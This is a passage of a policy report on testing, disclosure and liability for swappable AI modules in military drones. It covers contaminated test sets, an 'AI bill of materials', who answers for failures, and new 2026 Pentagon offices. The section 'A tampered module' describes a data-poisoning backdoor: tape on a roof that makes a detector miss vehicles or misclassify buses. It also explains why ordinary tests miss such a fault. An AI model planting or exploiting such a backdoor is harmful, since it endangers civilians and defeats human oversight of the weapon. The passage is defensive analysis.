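| What testers need | Why they need it | What interface rights provide |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the training data | To find conditions the module has never seen, and to keep its training images out of the test | Nothing |
| Known failure conditions | To test the likeliest weaknesses first | Nothing, unless the interface standard requires them |
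| Test access | To run the module thousands of times beside the old one | The means of connecting it, but not permission to run it |
| Logs | To reconstruct a wrong attack | A way to record the messages between modules, but not the processing inside them |

Suppose testers have 1,000 labelled images, and the vendor trained its module on 400 of them without telling anyone. Because of that training, the module gets all 400 right, along with 540 of the other 600. Its measured error rate is 6%, although it gets 10% of new images wrong. The independent test set that the Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires should prevent this. But testers can be sure the set contains no training images only if they know what the vendor trained on, or if they collected the images themselves and never released them.

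The manual also calls for records of the training data's sources and limitations. It warns that compressing a model or converting it for different hardware can affect it. A vendor might report excellent results for a large network and then deliver a compressed version that fits the aircraft's computer, so testers need to know which version produced the results.

Courtney would put this evidence into an "AI bill of materials" that comes with each model. It would describe the model and its data, record how the vendor trained the model, list pre-trained parts and other software, report the results of security tests, and state the government's rights to each component. This would be particularly useful when a program switches vendors.

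Licences can block access even when the technical evidence exists. Courtney points out that a commercial licence may limit a model to one program, one group of users or one environment. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum requires future AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". That requirement doesn't change older contracts or oblige vendors to explain how their modules fail.

Vendors have good reasons to resist full disclosure. Training data are expensive to collect, a competitor could copy them, and an enemy could exploit a list of failure conditions. Government testers could keep the material confidential or rely on a large hidden test. A hidden test is fairer to vendors that keep their methods secret, but it can miss a gap in the training data.

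### Who answers for the combination

If one company builds the whole aircraft, the government can hold that company responsible when the aircraft attacks a bus. If the government buys four modules from four companies, each company answers for its own contract. The government then has to answer for anything the contracts left out. A likely division for the example aircraft would be:

| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer for it |
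|---|---|
| The perception module exceeded a false-target limit in its contract | The perception vendor |
| Its scores were too high, but the contract specified only the message format | The government, which wrote the contract |
| The planner attacked with a civilian vehicle within 150 metres, although the perception module had reported it | The planning vendor |
| Both modules met their contracts, but nobody changed the 0.90 threshold | Whoever approved the combination |
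| Crews loaded two versions that nobody had tested together | The service that flies the aircraft |

The overconfident perception module could fit the second or fourth row, where no vendor has broken its contract. The service that owns the aircraft therefore needs a named integrator with enough engineers to find such problems and the authority to reject a module that meets its contract.

The Air Force leaves much of the integration work on its new uncrewed jets to the aircraft's manufacturer, which knows the aircraft best but may have a conflict of interest. Anduril, for example, builds the YFQ-44A and also makes mission software that competes with Shield AI's. If the cause of a failure is disputed, an integrator that sells one of the modules involved is a poor judge. Contracts could reduce the problem by requiring every vendor to give its logs to the government as well as to the integrator.

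### A tampered module

Deliberate faults are also a reason to examine where a module came from. Someone who can alter the training data can plant a hidden fault, such as one that makes a detector miss any vehicle with a certain pattern of tape on its roof but otherwise work normally. An enemy could then use the tape to hide its launchers from every aircraft with that module. A more dangerous fault would make the detector label taped buses as launchers.

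Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss this. The module could complete 2,995 runs without a failure because none of them included the tape. A digital signature would prove that the file on the aircraft is the one the testers approved, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had altered the data before training.

Having more competing vendors gives attackers more targets. With three vendors for each of its four modules, the program would have to vet 12 companies and their suppliers. Vendors often start from a network that someone else has already trained, so two competitors could unknowingly build detectors on the same tampered network, and both detectors would then have the same hidden fault. Program officials also told GAO that publicly available interfaces may help adversaries find cyber weaknesses. But a modular design lets a program remove a suspect module quickly if it has a trustworthy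 replacement.

Congress addressed these risks in the fiscal 2026 defense act. According to Courtney, section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, or until mid-June 2026, to write a security policy for AI. The policy must cover tampering with models, attacks through suppliers, and model files that attack the computer that loads them. Section 1513 requires a security framework that builds on the Pentagon's existing rules for contractors.

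Courtney worries most that these security rules are separate from the operational tests, so a module could pass those tests and still be easy to attack. The 2024 manual mentions robustness to adversarial inputs as an example of what testers measure. But testers need different methods to find a fault planted in a network than to find out whether a disguise can trick a sound one. Courtney recommends that every model's tests be required to include attacks by a specialist team, along with checks on any pre-trained parts.

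### The new offices of 2026

Two new organizations could eventually take over some of this work. In early July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. This manager could require the same evidence from vendors for many drones and keep one shared team of testers. But no known public document gives the manager a role in approving replaced modules, and a manager responsible for delivering drones would not be an independent check on them.

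The other is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a goal for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission statement does not mention testing or approving updates.

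The command's powers are still undecided. Creating it requires legislation, and the memo directs planners to discuss acquisition and "service-like authorities" with Congress by the end of December. The memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

Those powers will determine whether the command has to test its own updates. Under Directive 3000.09, the duty to test changes falls to the military departments, the defense agencies and one combatant command that buys its own equipment, US Special Operations Command. The 2023 text doesn't name the new command. If the command starts buying and updating autonomous weapons itself, the Pentagon would need to add it to that list or state which service remains responsible for the tests.
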